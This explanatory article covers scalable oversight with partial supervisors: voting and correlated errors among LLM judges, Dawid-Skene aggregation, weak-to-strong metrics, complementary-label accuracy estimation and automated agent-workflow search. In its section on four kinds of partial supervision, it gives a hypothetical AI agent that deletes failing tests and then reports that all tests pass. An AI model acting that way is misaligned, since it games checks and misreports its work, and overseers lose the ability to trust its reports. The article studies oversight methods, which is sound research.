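# Training AI with supervisors who each see only part of the problem

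## What partial supervision is and how to tell whether it works

A cardiologist can often tell that a patient's unexplained illness is not heart disease, but may be unable to name the illness because it belongs to a field they have no training in. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use this example in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* to describe a growing problem in AI development. One system can answer questions in medicine, finance and physics, while the people who check its answers have usually mastered one narrow area each. On a hard enough question, nobody available can confirm that the answer is right.

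In partial supervision, each supervisor knows, sees or judges only part of what determines whether an output is good. Researchers hope that many such judgements, combined well, can be used to measure and train a system better than any one supervisor could. This work is part of scalable oversight, a research area that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot fully check unaided.

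A supervisor here is a person, or a model standing in for one, whose judgements researchers use to measure or train an AI system. The student is the model that learns from those judgements. Ground truth means the correct answers, which the supervisors cannot fully supply. A label is a supervisor's recorded verdict on one item. An ordinary label marks an answer as correct, while a complementary label, like the cardiologist's, only marks one answer as wrong. Aggregation combines several supervisors' judgements into one label, score or training signal.

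### How human judgements train a model

The best-known way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences, typically by showing people two responses to the same request and asking which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements from those choices. The reward model gives every response a score, and in the standard version the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response. That chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when they differ by one point. Third, the language model produces new responses, the reward model scores them,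 and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

After the second step, the reward model takes the raters' place and has the same blind spots. If raters cannot tell a correct diagnosis from a confident wrong one, confident wrong ones will earn high scores, and training will produce more of them. Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, including reinforcement learning on problems where a program can verify the answer. This helps with arithmetic but much less with a diagnosis or a summary of a novel, which no program can verify.

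### Four ways to see only part of the problem

The cardiologist can read the whole file but lacks the knowledge to understand all of it. The obvious remedy is routing, which means sending each question to the supervisor most likely to know the answer. Routing works as long as someone can tell what kind of question it is and some specialist covers that kind.

Other supervisors lack time or access rather than knowledge. Someone who has read one chapter of a book can judge a summary of that chapter. To judge a summary of the whole book, somebody has to combine the judgments of the individual chapters. Readers who each saw only one chapter may all miss an error that involves several, such as misstating a motive that is introduced in chapter 3 and explained in chapter 30.

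A supervisor can also see everything but judge only one quality of it. If a stylist and a lawyer review a translated contract, they may disagree without either being mistaken, because the stylist is judging the prose and the lawyer is checking that the obligations are unchanged. They need a rule for trading one quality against the other, which a better-informed stylist wouldn't provide.

The worst case is a supervisor who does not see what the system did. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, might delete the tests its software fails and then report that the software passes all its tests. A client who sees only the report would approve the work. Ten more clients reading the same report would approve it too, so adding supervisors with the same view only increases confidence in the wrong conclusion.

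Partial supervision is different from unreliable supervision. A tired labeller may see and understand the whole item and still press the wrong button. Real supervisors are usually both partial and unreliable, but distinguishing the two problems is useful because the standard remedy for unreliability, asking more people and taking a vote, can work badly when supervisors have only partial knowledge.

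### Why a vote of specialists does badly

Suppose five specialists, each from a different field, answer two-option questions drawn equally from those fields. Each specialist is right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the others, where they guess.

One specialist working alone scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%.

If all five vote on every question, one voter knows the field and the other four answer by coin toss. When the knowledgeable voter is right, the majority is right if at least two of the other four guess correctly, which happens 11 times in 16. When the knowledgeable voter is wrong, at least three of the four must guess correctly, which happens 5 times in 16. The majority is therefore right 0.9 × 11/16 + 0.1 × 5/16 = 65% of the time, compared with 90% for perfect routing, where every question goes to its own specialist.

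Perfect routing, which sends each question to the right specialist, would therefore score 90%, while the vote scores 65%. On a heart question, the cardiologist alone scores 90%, but a vote scores 70% with two guessers added and 65% with four. The gap grows with more specialisation. With 21 fields and 21 specialists, the vote would score 57% and perfect routing would still score 90%. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Karotkin and Paroush (2003) with showing that adding much less competent voters can lower a majority's accuracy, because the drop in average ability outweighs the benefit of numbers.

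Voting has a good reputation because it works well when voters are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. If five such labellers are each right 70% of the time on every question, at least three of them are right on 84% of questions. With fifteen labellers, the majority is right on 95%. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, under which a majority of voters who are independently better than chance is more accurate than any one of them and approaches certainty as the group grows. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no rule for combining votes makes fewer errors than a simple majority when there are two equally likely options and the voters are independent and equally good. Majority voting works poorly for the five specialists because their accuracy differs widely on any particular question.

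Independence matters just as much. Suppose the five 70% labellers all learned from the same faulty textbook and get the same 30% of questions wrong. Their vote is then right 70% of the time, no better than a single labeller. Now suppose the textbook causes all five to get only 20% of questions wrong, and on the rest each is right 87.5% of the time, independently. Each labeller still averages 70%, but the vote is right 79% of the time, compared with 84% if all their errors were independent. Mistakes that several supervisors tend to make on the same items are called correlated errors, and voting can't cancel them, however many supervisors vote.

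How correlated are real supervisors? For AI models, very. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The majority of the nine models was right on 72.0% of items, against 71.8% for the best single model. Had the models kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the vote should have reached about 94%. Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes,

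$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 come out at 2.18 votes. Kohli chose the items so that many were ones on which people themselves disagree, which might seem to stack the deck, but the figure rises only to 2.67 on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Human panels did better, at an estimated four to six effective votes out of ten. That estimate is rough, since Kohli drew the ten labels at random from the pool of annotations and did not follow individual annotators.

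A legal test produced similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 four-option questions to 15 models. The majority vote scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. Weak models in the pool explain little of the majority's error, because 15 independent voters with the same average accuracy, about 75%, would have produced a correct majority on roughly 98% of questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

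Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen people picking at random among four options would include at least one correct answer on 98.7% of questions, so the paper is too generous in concluding that the collective "knows" the answer even though voting cannot extract it. A correct answer within the group is of little use without a way to identify who gave it.

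Better models may not help here. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that errors are substantially more correlated among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Many experiments on partial supervision use models in place of human specialists, and these models may share mistakes that a cardiologist and an oncologist would not.

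### Estimating reliability without the answers

If some supervisors are better than others, an aggregator should give the better ones more weight. This requires a way to measure each supervisor's reliability without having the correct answers to check against.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records that contain errors, where the patient's "true" response is unavailable. The idea is that reliable people tend to agree with each other. The method describes each supervisor with a table, called a confusion matrix, that lists how often they give each answer for each possible truth. Unlike a single accuracy score, this table can show that a radiologist almost never misses a tumour but often reports one that is not there.

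To fill in the tables, Dawid and Skene use expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure that alternates between two estimates, each of which depends on the other. It can begin with a plain majority vote as a provisional set of correct answers. Comparing each supervisor with those answers gives a first estimate of everyone's confusion matrix. The expectation step then recalculates how probable each answer is for each item, and now the better supervisors count for more:

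$$p(y_i = k) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(k, z_{im})$$

Here $y_i$ is the unknown true answer to item $i$, $z_{im}$ is the answer that supervisor $m$ gave, $\pi_k$ is how common answer $k$ is overall, and $\theta_m(k, j)$ is the probability that supervisor $m$ answers $j$ when the truth is $k$. The maximisation step goes the other way and re-estimates the supervisors from the new probabilities:

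$$\theta_m(k, j) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, z_{im} = j} p(y_i = k)}{\sum_i p(y_i = k)}$$

It also resets $\pi_k$ to the average of $p(y_i = k)$ over all items. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing, a process Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure".

This can overturn a majority vote. Suppose three labellers answer yes-or-no questions, and after the first round one appears to be 90% reliable and the other two 60%. On one question, the 90% labeller says yes and the other two say no, so a majority vote returns no. If yes and no are equally common overall, the expectation step gives yes a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and no a weight of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so the probability of yes is 80%.

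The method assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, the supervisors' responses are independent of each other. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies this strong assumption as the key one. Correlated errors violate it. Five labellers who rely on the same faulty textbook will constantly agree with each other, and the method will count their agreement as evidence of reliability. On Kohli's sentence pairs, Dawid-Skene aggregation scored 70.7%, slightly below the plain vote. Aggregation also needs several labels per item, as Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) point out in *REALM*, so it can't be used when a tight budget covers only one label for each.

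Agreement between supervisors can be uninformative even when they are independent, as the five specialists are. On a heart question, the four who are guessing each agree with the cardiologist half the time and with one another half the time. If both options are correct equally often, all 32 possible patterns of five answers are equally common, so even unlimited data would not show which specialist is the cardiologist. Agreement is informative only when several supervisors know something about the same questions, which extreme specialisation prevents. Routing then has to rely on outside information, such as a note of each question's field and each supervisor's training, or a few questions with known answers.

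### Three tests of success

Researchers can test whether a student trained on combined judgements beats the best single supervisor. If it doesn't, the money spent on the other supervisors was wasted. A student sometimes outperforms the supervisor who taught it, so a stricter test compares the student with others that each learned from one supervisor alone. Researchers can also test whether the student beats the aggregated labels it learned from. If it does, training has added something the combined judgements lacked. Finally, they can test whether the student matches one trained on ground truth, which Ghiasvand and colleagues use as their upper bound.

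Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that none of these three implies another. The reason is easy to see with some invented accuracies.

| Situation | Best single supervisor | Aggregated labels | Student | Student trained on ground truth | Test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent labellers, capable student | 70% | 84% | 80% | 90% | Beats the best supervisor |
| One strong supervisor outvoted by weak ones | 90% | 84% | 87% | 93% | Beats the aggregated labels |
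| Five independent labellers, very small student | 70% | 84% | 68% | 68% | Matches ground-truth training |

People tend to forget the last row. A student can perform as well as one trained on ground truth simply because it is too limited to benefit from better labels.

Li and Cai give exact conditions for a simplified student, one that fits its labels by least squares within a fixed set of functions it can represent. Error here means average squared distance from the truth. The error in the aggregated labels splits into a part $I$ that the student can represent, and so inherits, and a part $F$ that it cannot represent, and so filters out. The student also has an error $A$ that would remain even with perfect labels. Then

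$$\text{label error} = I + F, \qquad \text{student error} = A + I$$

The student beats its labels exactly when $F$ is larger than $A$. It matches ground-truth training exactly when $I$ is zero. It beats the best supervisor when $A + I$ is smaller than that supervisor's own error. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors' average error is 5, made up of parts of size 4 and 1, and $A$ is 2. If the student filters out the 4 and inherits the 1, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it filters out the 1 and inherits the 4, its error is 2 + 4 = 6. Equally accurate supervisors can therefore produce better or worse students, depending on which of their mistakes the student can copy. Full fine-tuning of a language model is not linear in this way, so the formulas show what can happen but can't be used to forecast the results for a particular system.

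Unlabelled data cannot show whether a student is better than its supervisor either. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' answers and the trained students are all identical. In one, a student trained on a certain supervisor's labels is better than that supervisor, and in the other it is worse, so only evidence about the truth can distinguish the two situations.

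A common way to put the result in one number is performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, defined for experiments in which a weak model supplies the labels for a stronger one:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on ground truth. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

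Performance gap recovered (PGR) doesn't show how large the gap is. If a supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if those scores are 78%, 79% and 80%, although the student gains only one point. With several supervisors, PGR also depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose the 60% belongs to the best single supervisor and the aggregated labels score 66%. Measured from the labels, the same 70% student has recovered 4 points out of 14, a PGR of 0.29.

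The ceiling is also the one figure researchers would not have in the situation that motivates this work. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that tasks beyond human ability to evaluate will have no ground truth to train on or score against. Their experiments, like most in this area, therefore use tasks whose answers the researchers already know, with supervisors too weak to supply all of them.

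## Specialists who can only rule answers out

A cardiologist who can say only "this is not heart disease" has still narrowed down the answer. Yin and colleagues worked out how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such verdicts, in a paper released in October 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. Their method is for multiple-choice questions where each option belongs to a different field. For example, a hospital with specialists in cardiology, oncology, neurology and gastroenterology might want to test a diagnostic model on questions with four options, one from each field.

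For each question, the hospital picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the answer is the option from their field. If the specialist says yes, the hospital gets an ordinary label, and if they say no, it gets a complementary label. No specialist has to name a diagnosis outside their field, and nobody has to guess in advance which field the question belongs to, as they would with routing.

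Because the specialist is picked at random, every question, easy or hard, has a one-in-four chance of going to the right one. The questions with ordinary labels are therefore a fair sample of the test. The rejected options are also a fair sample of the wrong answers, because when the correct answer lies outside the chosen specialist's field, that specialist is equally likely to reject any of the three wrong options. The accuracy estimate depends on both samples being fair.

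*Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) proposed the yes-or-no question as a way to get cheaper labels from crowdworkers, who can say whether a picture belongs to one randomly chosen class much faster than they can search a long list for the right one. Yin and colleagues later applied the same question to specialists who could not pick the right class from the full list at all.

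### From rejected options to an accuracy score

The hospital now counts how often the model's answer differs from the option the specialist ruled out. Call that share $q$, the number of options $K$ and the model's true accuracy $A$. When the model is right, it always avoids the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of $K-1$ wrong options, and the specialist has rejected one of those at random, so the model avoids it with probability $(K-2)/(K-1)$. Together,

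$$q = A + (1-A)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1} = \frac{A+K-2}{K-1}$$

and solving for the accuracy gives

$$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

With four options and a model that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time, the model's estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. Counting errors gives the same result. The model chose the ruled-out option 10% of the time, and for every wrong answer a specialist catches, two more go uncaught because the specialist ruled out a different wrong option, so 30% of the model's answers are wrong.

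The correction is large. A model that guesses at random among four options avoids the ruled-out one 75% of the time, and the formula converts this to 25%, the model's expected accuracy.

Yin and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the test. But it covers only the test as a whole, so the hospital learns that about 30% of the model's answers are wrong and can identify only a third of those errors.

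### How many noes equal one full answer

Multiplying $q$ by $K-1$ also multiplies its random error. Statisticians measure that error by the variance, the average squared distance between an estimate and its expected value. With $n_c$ complementary labels, or $n_o$ ordinary ones, the variances are

$$\text{Var}_{\text{comp}} = \frac{(A+K-2)(1-A)}{n_c}, \qquad \text{Var}_{\text{ord}} = \frac{A(1-A)}{n_o}$$

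For the 70% model, 300 ordinary labels give an estimate with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 2.6 percentage points. With 300 complementary labels it is 5.2 points. To make the two equally precise, the hospital needs

$$n_c = \left(1 + \frac{K-2}{A}\right) n_o$$

which comes to about 3.9 complementary labels for each ordinary one.

With four options, three complementary labels that rule out different answers to the same question identify the correct one. But the hospital's labels are spread over different questions, so it needs more than three to match one ordinary label unless the model is perfect. The number is much higher with many options and a weak model. With 16 options and a model that is 20% accurate, one ordinary label is worth 71 complementary ones.

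Small improvements are also hard to detect. With four options, a five-point gain in accuracy moves $q$ by only 1.7 points. This matters if developers use the score to choose between versions of a system, as Yin and colleagues did with AI agents.

The paper's error bounds hold at any sample size but are loose. With four options and 300 complementary labels, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence only that the estimate is within about 24 points of the truth. The usual approximation of two standard deviations gives about 10 points.

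### Combining yeses and noes

The protocol produces both kinds of label, and using only one would waste data. Suppose the hospital consults specialists on 400 questions and gets 100 yeses and 300 noes. The model agrees with 74 of the 100 ordinary labels, for an estimated accuracy of 74%. It avoids the ruled-out option on 268 of the other 300 questions, for an estimated accuracy of 68%.

Yin and colleagues offer two ways to combine these estimates. One is inverse-variance weighting, which averages them with weights inversely proportional to their variances, so the more precise estimate counts for more. Here the ordinary labels get a weight of about 60% and the complementary labels 40%, and the combined estimate is 71.6%. Its standard deviation is about 3.4 points, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary labels alone and 5.3 for the complementary labels alone.

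Maximum likelihood looks for the accuracy that would make the observed counts most probable. If $S_o$ is the number of ordinary labels the model matched and $S_c$ the number of ruled-out options it avoided, that accuracy is the value of $A$ that maximises

$$S_o \log A + (n_o - S_o)\log(1-A) + S_c \log q + (n_c - S_c)\log(1-q)$$

where $q$ depends on $A$ as before. For the hospital it is 71.4%. In the paper's own tests, the two methods never differed by more than about 0.2 points.

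Maximum likelihood has the practical advantage of always returning a possible accuracy. The complementary formula alone would give −20% for a model that avoided only 60% of the ruled-out options in a four-option test. Inverse-variance weighting has a smaller flaw. Its average is not exactly unbiased when the weights come from the same data as the estimates, as they did in the experiments, but it still approaches the true accuracy as the labels accumulate.

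### Tests with simulated specialists

Yin and colleagues simulated the specialists' labels instead of collecting them from real cardiologists or financial analysts. They took benchmarks with known answers and had a program produce the complementary labels by drawing wrong options at random, because, they explain, collecting real judgements on superhuman tasks would have been too expensive. The simulated labels were therefore never mistaken, and each wrong option was equally likely to be ruled out. Tests like these can show that the formulas work on the outputs of real language models with a realistic number of labels, but not that specialists would supply such labels.

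The first four benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic and professional subjects; MedQA, which uses questions from US medical licensing exams; GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; and a multiple-choice version of the competition problems in MATH. The models tested were small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano on MATH and GPT-5-nano on the rest. Each accuracy below is the average of three runs, with the typical standard deviation within a run in brackets.

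| Benchmark | Options | Ordinary labels | Same number of complementary labels | Both, inverse-variance weighted | All the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.3% (±2.4) | 77.0% (±8.0) | 78.0% (±1.8) | 78.0% |
| MedQA | 4 | 92.9% (±1.5) | 92.7% (±2.7) | 91.9% (±1.1) | 92.7% |
| GPQA | 4 | 64.2% (±4.4) | 59.2% (±9.4) | 65.1% (±3.3) | 59.5% |
| MATH | 5 | 47.6% (±2.9) | 48.4% (±7.7) | 44.9% (±2.4) | 44.2% |
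| MATH, with written reasoning | 5 | 84.9% (±2.1) | 80.4% (±5.0) | 83.9% (±1.6) | 83.9% |

The ordinary samples had 300 labels each, or 120 for GPQA. The combined estimate came closest to the score on all the answers, with an average error of 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for ordinary labels alone. It also used far more labels, because Yin and colleagues added $K-1$ complementary labels for every ordinary one. On MMLU-Pro, the 2,700 complementary labels reduced the standard deviation from 2.4 to 1.8 points, as much as about 230 more ordinary labels would have.

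One result fits the theory less well. When Yin and colleagues used enough complementary labels to match the variance of the ordinary sample, the estimates should have been about as good as those from the ordinary sample. The complementary-label estimates missed by 2.8 points on average and were too low on four of the five tests. With three runs per test, this may be due to chance.

The financial test is closer to the method's intended use. In EDINET-Bench, a model classifies Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, each of which has analysts who specialise in it. With 496 reports, the protocol yields about 31 yeses and 465 noes. The yeses alone gave an accuracy estimate of 19.4%, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The noes alone gave 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points, so a single run could easily produce a negative estimate. Combining them gave 18.0% (±6.5), so the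 465 analysts' verdicts would have added very little precision.

More data helped. On an enlarged set of 3,269 reports, the estimates were 21.7% (±2.9) from the yeses, 26.6% (±5.9) from the noes and 22.6% (±2.6) from the combination. On Medical Abstracts, where the model sorts summaries of medical papers by type of disease, they were 70.4% (±1.0), 68.8% (±1.1) and 69.7% (±0.7), respectively. Yin and colleagues compare these estimates only with each other, not with a score on all the answers, so the results show how steady the estimates are but give less evidence of whether they are correct.

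### Asking one specialist or asking them in turn

If every option has a specialist, the hospital could instead ask the specialists the same question in turn until one says yes. If the first three all say no, the fourth option is correct by elimination. So whenever a question fits the protocol exactly, the hospital can get the ground truth, and the only reason to stop after one no is to save the specialists' time.

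Does it save any? Yin and colleagues don't make this comparison, but the answer follows from their variance formulas. Count each time a specialist looks at a question as one consultation. Four consultations spread over four questions produce, on average, one yes and three noes. Each no is worth $A/(A+2)$ of an ordinary label, so the four consultations are worth

$$1 + \frac{3A}{A+2}$$

ordinary labels. If the hospital asks in turn instead, the right answer emerges after one, two, three or three consultations with equal probability. That is 2.25 on average, so four consultations buy 4/2.25 = 1.78 ordinary labels whatever the model's accuracy.

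Spreading the consultations out is slightly better than asking in turn when the model is right 80% of the time, at 1.86 labels against 1.78. The two methods tie when it is right 70% of the time, and spreading them out is worse at 50%, with 1.60 labels. The differences are small, and asking in turn also shows which answers were wrong.

Asking specialists in turn compares better as the number of options grows. With 16 options, spreading consultations out is better only if the model's accuracy is above about 89%. On the original EDINET-Bench set, 496 consultations in turn would have produced about 59 full answers and a standard deviation of around 5 points, lower than the 6.5 from the combined estimate.

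A shortage of specialists is no reason to use the random method either. If the hospital has no gastroenterologist, three noes from the others still identify the answer. Under random selection, nobody would ever reject the gastroenterology option, so a model that chose it whenever it was unsure would never be caught. If those were its only errors, its accuracy calculated from the noes would be 100%. When two or more fields have no specialist, asking in turn will leave some questions unresolved. The hospital can then get only partial answers, but the accuracy formula no longer applies without changes.

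### Training a model on wrong answers

The accuracy formula came out of complementary-label learning, a line of research that trains classifiers (models that sort inputs into fixed classes) on complementary labels. Training normally works by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is bad. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, showed how to rewrite any loss so that it needs only complementary labels:

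$$\bar{\ell}(k) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell(j) - (K-1)\,\ell(k)$$

Here $k$ is the ruled-out class and $\ell(j)$ is the model's loss if class $j$ were correct. The new loss equals the ordinary one when averaged over evenly drawn complementary labels.

Accuracy is the simplest case. Let $\ell(j)$ be 0 if the model answered $j$ and 1 otherwise. The formula then gives $K-1$ when the model chose the ruled-out option and 0 when it didn't. In the hospital's first example, the model chose the ruled-out option 10% of the time, so the formula gives 3 × 10% = 30%, the same error rate as before.

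The minus sign makes this loss harder to train on than to measure with. A flexible network can push the loss below zero by becoming extremely confident that each training example does not belong to its ruled-out class, without getting better at finding the right one. When Ishida and colleagues trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits, the loss went negative after about 100 passes through the data. The classifier's accuracy on new digits peaked at about the same time and then declined. To counter this, they monitored each class's share of the loss and reversed the direction of training when that share became negative.

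Having many classes is a harder problem to solve. In the 2017 experiments, classifiers trained only on complementary labels recognised about 95% of digits when there were three to choose from and between 56% and 59% when there were ten. Adding a few ordinary labels helped a lot. On a set of postal digits, training on a small sample of ordinary labels gave 43.7% accuracy, training on nine times as many complementary labels gave 28.5%, and training on both gave 59.3%.

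### When the specialist is wrong

Real specialists will sometimes rule out the correct answer. Suppose 5% of their labels do this, regardless of what the model answered, and consider again the model that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions. On the other 95% of labels, it avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time, as before. On the faulty 5%, it avoids that option only when its own answer is wrong, which is 30% of the time. So $q$ becomes 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87, and the model's estimated accuracy falls from 70% to 3 × 0.87 − 2 = 61%.

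Collecting more labels won't recover those nine points. If 5% of ordinary labels named a random wrong option, the loss would be three points. A 5% error rate is plausible. A specialist's "no" can be wrong only when the question is in their field, so with four fields, that rate means specialists miss about one in six of their own cases.

Whether the estimate is too high or too low also depends on which questions the specialists get wrong. If they and the model struggle with the same cases, a faulty no can hide the model's mistake. In the extreme case, every faulty no falls on a question the model also got wrong, and the estimate rises to 75%.

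*CLImage* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people make this mistake. Crowdworkers saw an image and four randomly drawn classes, and had to pick one that was incorrect. Across four datasets, they mistakenly picked the correct class 2.8% to 5.2% of the time. These error rates are low, but somebody clicking at random on the ten-class images would be wrong only 10% of the time.

These few errors sharply lowered the accuracy of the trained models. On one ten-class set, the best of ten methods reached 64% accuracy with clean simulated labels and 38% with the human ones, while ordinary labels gave 83%. When Wang and colleagues removed the faulty labels, most of the gap between simulated and human labels closed. The human labels came from crowdworkers sorting small pictures for a fraction of a cent each, so the error rates may not carry over to oncologists. Still, the drop is a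 reason to be careful with any result that relies on simulated noes, including all the tests by Yin and colleagues.

Yin and colleagues reply that uncertain answers are a form of noise, and that training methods already exist that tolerate noisy complementary labels. This reply is weak, because one such method scored 20% on the human ten-class labels in the *CLImage* tests, the lowest of the ten methods. These methods are also meant for training a classifier, and don't by themselves correct an accuracy estimate. A hospital could correct for its specialists' error rate if it knew it, but it would need some questions with known answers to find that rate.

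### When people choose what to reject

The protocol gives specialists no choice about which option they judge. If the hospital let them reject any option they liked, the estimate of the model's accuracy could be far off. Take a model that is right 70% of the time. If specialists always rejected the most far-fetched diagnosis, one the model never gives, $q$ would be 1 and the estimate 100%. If they always rejected the most tempting wrong diagnosis, and the model's errors all fell there, $q$ would be 0.7 and the estimate 10%.

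When people can choose which label to rule out, they choose unevenly. *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an annotator who knows monkeys better than prairie dogs and so tends to label a meerkat "not a monkey". The crowdworkers in *CLImage* also favoured some labels, such as "airplane" and "automobile".

Yu and colleagues correct for this with a table of probabilities, in which $Q_{ij}$ is the chance that annotators reject class $j$ when the truth is class $i$. If the classifier gives class $i$ a probability of $g_i$, the chance of seeing $j$ as the complementary label is

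$$P(\text{label says "not } j\text{"}) = \sum_{i \neq j} Q_{ij}\, g_i$$

Training then adjusts the classifier until these predictions match the annotators' labels. To fill in the table, researchers need a small set of clear-cut examples, perhaps ten per class, whose true class they know. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (Wang, Ishida and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that doesn't need these examples. It allows some classes to be ruled out more often than others and requires only an estimate of how common each class is.

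Yin and colleagues point to both papers as ways to handle biased answers. Their own protocol prevents one kind of bias by drawing the option at random, but the random draw can't stop an overly cautious specialist from wrongly saying no.

Training can work better when some wrong labels are ruled out more often than others. With 100 classes, ruling out one wrong label, each with an equal chance of being chosen, leaves 99 possibilities, and methods that rely on such labels barely learn. Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, sorted images into groups that looked alike and gave each group its own fixed set of four candidate labels. A model that can read both images and text then picked a wrong label for each image from its group's set. Accuracy rose from 6% to 46% on a 100-class benchmark and from 4% to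 32% on a 200-class benchmark.

This works because, if only a few groups can ever receive the label "not a truck", that label helps identify which group an image came from. Some of the information therefore comes from the network that grouped the images, not from whoever rejected the label. The accuracy formula requires labels to be drawn evenly and would be unreliable with this method, so an organisation that wants to use rejected labels for both testing and training may have to collect them in two different ways.

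### Overlapping fields and open-ended tasks

Medical fields overlap. Cancer treatment causes some heart problems, and a cardiologist and an oncologist might each say such a case belongs to their field, although the test counts only one option as correct. The ordinary label would then depend on which of them the hospital asked.

For overlapping expertise, Yin and colleagues refer to research on items with several complementary labels. In *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (2019), Feng, Kaneko and colleagues found that a classifier learns more when training treats all the classes ruled out for an item as one set than when it splits them into separate labels. This is useful if a doctor can reject three diagnoses at once, but not if two specialists both say yes to the same case.

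The method also needs a list of options, and most work doesn't come with one. Yin and colleagues argue that some open-ended tasks can be recast as multiple choice without dividing the work into smaller tasks. When a large online service fails, for instance, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault lies in theirs, and each "not ours" is a complementary label. This works well when the fault is inside one component. But if two components work properly alone and fail only in combination, every engineer can truthfully say no, because the list doesn't include the correct answer. Yin and colleagues accept that the framework would need revising for problems that are hard to turn into options, and that neither a yes nor a no has a reliable meaning when the truth itself is ambiguous.

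## Using rejected answers to design AI agents

Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to improve AI systems through automated agent design. An agent here is a workflow, a short program that takes a question, sends one or more prompts to a language model and returns an answer. One workflow might ask the model for five answers and return the most common one, while another might ask for an answer, a critique and then a revision.

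In automated agent design, a language model writes the workflows. A program runs each one on a validation set, which is a set of questions reserved for comparing workflows, and the scores influence what the model proposes next. These scores normally come from known correct answers, but Yin and colleagues computed them from answer options that had been ruled out.

They describe this as training, but the search changes only the workflow, not the language model's weights, which are the internal numbers that training normally adjusts. A better workflow can help a model use the medical knowledge it already has, but can't add to that knowledge.

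### How ADAS and AFlow search

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, introduced the search method that Yin and colleagues call ADAS. It keeps an archive of workflows and their scores, which starts with well-known hand-designed workflows. Each round has four steps:

1. The designing model, or "meta agent", reads the archive, describes an idea for a new workflow and writes the code.
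2. It reviews its own design twice to check that the idea is new.
3. A program runs the workflow on the validation set. If the code fails, the meta agent can try up to five times to repair it.
4. The program adds the workflow and its score to the archive.

Hu and colleagues, using ordinary labels and 30 rounds, raised accuracy on a multilingual maths benchmark to 53.4%, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed workflow. On GPQA, accuracy rose only from 31.6% to 34.6%, with a margin of error of 3.2 points on each figure. They suspect the model didn't know enough science for a better workflow to help much.

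Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, organise the search as a tree, using a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method for exploring a large set of branching choices. Each point in the tree is a complete workflow, and each branch is a change to it. The search starts from a blank template and a set of ready-made parts, such as one that reviews an answer and one that chooses among several. A round goes as follows:

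1. The program picks a workflow to build on, either the blank template or one of the best so far, with better odds for higher scores.
2. A language model makes one change to it, after reading which earlier changes helped or hurt and a log of predicted and expected answers.
3. The program runs the new workflow on the validation set five times and averages the scores.
4. It records the score and whether the change helped, for use in later rounds.

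In one search on school maths problems, adding parts and rewriting prompts raised the score, but adding a reviewer that changed answers without reasoning about them lowered it. Across six benchmarks, the workflows found with ordinary labels scored an average of 80.3, compared with 76.0 for the best hand-designed method. A search is fairly cheap, at about 44 US dollars for 20 rounds of AFlow according to *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025).

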